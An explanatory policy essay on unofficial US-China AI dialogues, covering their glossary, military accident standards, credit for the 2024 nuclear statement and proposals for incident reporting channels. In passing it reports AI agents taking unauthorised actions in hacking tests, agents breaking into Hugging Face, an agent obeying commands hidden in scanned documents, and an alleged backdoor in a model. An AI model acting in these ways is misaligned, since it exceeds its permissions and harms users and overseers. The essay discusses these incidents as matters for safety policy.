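The teams' main public product is a glossary, released in August 2024. For each term, they set out how each government's agencies define it and discussed why the definitions differ, rather than trying to agree on a single definition. A glossary cannot reveal faults in AI systems, but it can prevent officials in Washington and Beijing from interpreting a warning about an "autonomous" weapon differently.

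A separate series of talks has examined weapons accidents in more detail. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) includes interviews with two American participants, one of them Jack Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In one exercise's scenario, an algorithm's mistake killed a pilot from the other country. The participants concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the military responsible had already worked extensively on safety standards and openness.

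They therefore drafted standards for investigating such accidents. Neither country would let the other investigate its accidents, so the standards are meant to assure each country that the other will find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers have fixed it. The American team planned to finish the draft in Thailand in May 2024 and met Pentagon officials before the trip. Neither military has said publicly that it follows the standards.

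### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear statement?

Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is the most important result anyone has credited to unofficial talks on AI. The order of events can help test whether those talks contributed to it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue begins |
| 2022 | The United States adopts human control of nuclear decisions as its own policy |
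| June 2023 | Jake Sullivan says Washington will seek a global agreement on it |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI, but make no nuclear statement |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams of experts accept human control |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva |
| September 2024 | China declines to endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make the statement in Lima |

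Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The dates make this unlikely. Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so officials were already working on it when the glossary came out in August 2024. Kahl made a smaller claim, saying his group was proud that the two presidents had endorsed a principle its members agreed on.

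The group had reached that agreement first. Seven months before the Lima meeting, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams believed humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That is close to what the presidents said, but it is also close to existing American policy, so we cannot tell from the wording whether Chinese officials took the idea from the experts or from American diplomats.

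The American government was already considering the subject independently of the dialogue. In 2023, Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reported Sullivan's plan, and that November Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* already described nuclear weapons as a likely topic for official talks. Any influence the dialogue had must therefore have been mainly on the Chinese side, where there is the least evidence. Sullivan describes the obstacles there as a general suspicion of American proposals and a reluctance to break with Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. A meeting of scholars could ease the suspicion but do little about China's reluctance to break with Russia.

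China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text suggests that the experts' view was not yet government policy that September, although Beijing may have objected to other parts of the text. On the day of the Lima statement, a reporter asked Sullivan how China's position had changed. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he replied that there had been no such agreement a year earlier and left reporters "to fill in the gaps".

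Others credit different meetings. AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* says the official Geneva talks produced the agreement. An anonymous participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the leaders' agenda in 2023 without unofficial dialogues. That is plausible, since officials rarely bring their leaders an unfamiliar subject, but the participant has an interest in crediting such dialogues.

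The unofficial talks probably made the idea familiar to Chinese experts, and perhaps through them to officials, but no public evidence shows that the statement would have failed without the talks. A Chinese negotiator's account, or a government paper that cited the dialogue, would be much stronger evidence than anything now available. Even if the dialogue deserves full credit, it helped two governments state a principle, which is easier than getting either to admit a failure.

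### Which findings get through

Contact between researchers can replace official warnings only if a finding reaches the other side, arrives in time, is credible, contains enough detail and gets to someone who can act on it. The table compares the three main forms of contact on these five conditions.

| Finding | Published papers | Conference conversations | Organised dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
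| Safety method | Usually meet all five, if the authors release their tools | Add practical detail for those who can attend | Good for choosing which methods to compare; too short to teach them |
| General failure mode | Usually meet all five, since readers can repeat the test | Can be months faster than a paper | Reach people who advise officials, but with less detail |
| Specific vulnerability | Lack detail, because authors withhold it | Reach the right developer only by luck, and may break the law | Too slow, and the engineers who could repair it are rarely there |
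| Incident report | Credible if outsiders investigated; often late | Hard to tell from rumour | Can settle what a report should contain, but members cannot release one |

Papers are best suited to sharing information about general failure modes. On 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests of their hacking ability. Nine days later, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) discussed them for a Chinese audience. Dong Ting is a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but she could learn of the report without a meeting because the institute had published it. Her article shows that the information reached Chinese readers quickly, but not that any Chinese developer changed its tests.

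Software can cross the border in the same way. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. If so, a Chinese model that anyone could download directly helped in an American emergency without any dialogue.

Organised dialogues are too infrequent for urgent warnings. Brookings and Tsinghua met about once every six months up to January 2025, so someone who discovered a fault between meetings would have waited about three months, on average, for the next one. IDAIS meets slightly less often. Participants can call each other between meetings, and personal contacts may be the most valuable thing a dialogue creates. But a scholar in Beijing who gets a call about a hijacked AI agent must still persuade a company or ministry to act, perhaps without being able to say how the caller knows.

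Suspected flaws in a rival's product are more likely to lead to public accusations. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Such an announcement can protect Chinese users, but it gives the American developer a reason to defend itself before checking the evidence.

Military incidents fail the first condition because people who know about a classified failure are not free to discuss it. War games are a partial substitute because they let people discuss a realistic accident without revealing a real one. Players can learn from a game that neither side would believe the other's explanation of an accident, but not that a particular type of weapon has started to misidentify aircraft.

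### Objections to the dialogues

Some critics fear that safety talks will help China build better AI. RAND points to interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model. It is mainly meant to help people check that a system is safe, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably make most of the same discoveries themselves, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter.

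The published statements carry almost no risk of this kind because they contain no techniques. But a meeting that avoids every useful technical detail cannot teach anyone how to repair a system. Participants could reduce the risk of sharing such details by working on open models and published methods, which both countries already have.

Spying is a related concern. One of the Americans in the Thailand series assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to gather intelligence. He did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Chinese officials and an intelligence report would get it there faster. The risk is that such a report could also include a careless remark.

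A second objection is that the Chinese state influences who attends and what they say. Pacific Forum (2024) describes a security dialogue whose two Chinese partners were think tanks affiliated with the army and the foreign ministry. USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* warns that pressure to follow the political line can affect even unofficial talks. If Americans hear the same view from ten Chinese experts, all ten may therefore be repeating an official position.

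But participants are also useful because of their ties to the state. An independent professor may speak more freely but have no way to get a warning to the army. The American teams choose former officials such as Kahl and Shanahan for the same reason. The best mix would include both kinds of participants, although China's travel restrictions make independent ones harder to invite.

Dialogues could also give governments political cover, letting them appear to deal with a danger while doing nothing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, a member of the American team, says that governments have "total deniability" about what the experts agree on. Officials can therefore ignore the results without consequence. Unofficial talks continued during the two years after Geneva, when the governments held no formal talks on AI. It is hard to tell whether the unofficial talks made that gap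 easier to tolerate or maintained the contacts that officials needed when they returned.

Contact with Chinese experts can also be politically risky, so a politician looking for cover could find a safer way to get it. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited two such experts to a public discussion of AI risks, Bessent responded that the real threat was letting any other country set the global standard, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese*.

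The hardest objection to answer is that experts keep agreeing and little changes. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 asked for incident reporting, and two years later the US and Chinese governments each published plans for an incident channel, but the AI incidents of 2026 are a more obvious cause than their statement. Ryan Hass of Brookings replies that progress is uneven, with several fruitless meetings followed by a sudden advance. He may be right, but supporters could say the same of a dialogue that never achieved anything. Organisers could make their work easier to judge by publishing a few specific requests after each meeting and reporting a year later which ones anyone had carried out.

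### Proposals for better contact

Several proposals would connect experts more closely with governments. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about how advanced AI fails, while governments have the power to handle a crisis. She suggests naming emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and setting up a joint technical group that meets regularly. She also wants meetings online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without fearing that taking part will make later travel harder.

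In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing official dialogue modeled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. China has suspended the maritime talks during political disputes, so a regular schedule offers only limited protection against interruption.

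The people at each end of a hotline also need to understand the message. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* points out that existing hotlines lack specialists who can judge how serious an AI incident is. The line between the defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

An agreed format for incident reports would save time. Bucknall and colleagues say any standard would have to specify which incidents count, what information to share and who should receive it. A line explaining how the recipient can test the claim would also help. For example, a report that an agent obeys commands hidden in scanned documents could include a harmless scan for Chinese engineers to try on their own agents.

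Experts can draft such a form before governments are ready to adopt it, and war games would be a good way to test it. One team could fill in the form after an invented accident, and the other could decide from the form alone whether it was facing a mistake or an attack. If most players guessed wrong, the form would need more information.

Military failures need a different solution, because the people reporting them must be allowed to know about them. A government could appoint a few scientists as go-betweens, with access to classified information and written permission to pass on approved findings. The weapons scientists who worked with Russia in the 1990s did something similar. A go-between who learned that an intelligence agency's secret AI agent had been hijacked could tell a Chinese counterpart which type of document to test, without naming the agent or the network.

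This would work best for general failure modes. A go-between could still pass on only what officials approved, and a rival might suspect that the advice was meant to waste its engineers' time. The scientists would also be at personal risk, because a later government might treat authorised contact as disloyalty, as some American officials did with the laboratory exchange with China after the Cox Report. Few capable people would accept the job without legal protection that outlasted the government that appointed them.
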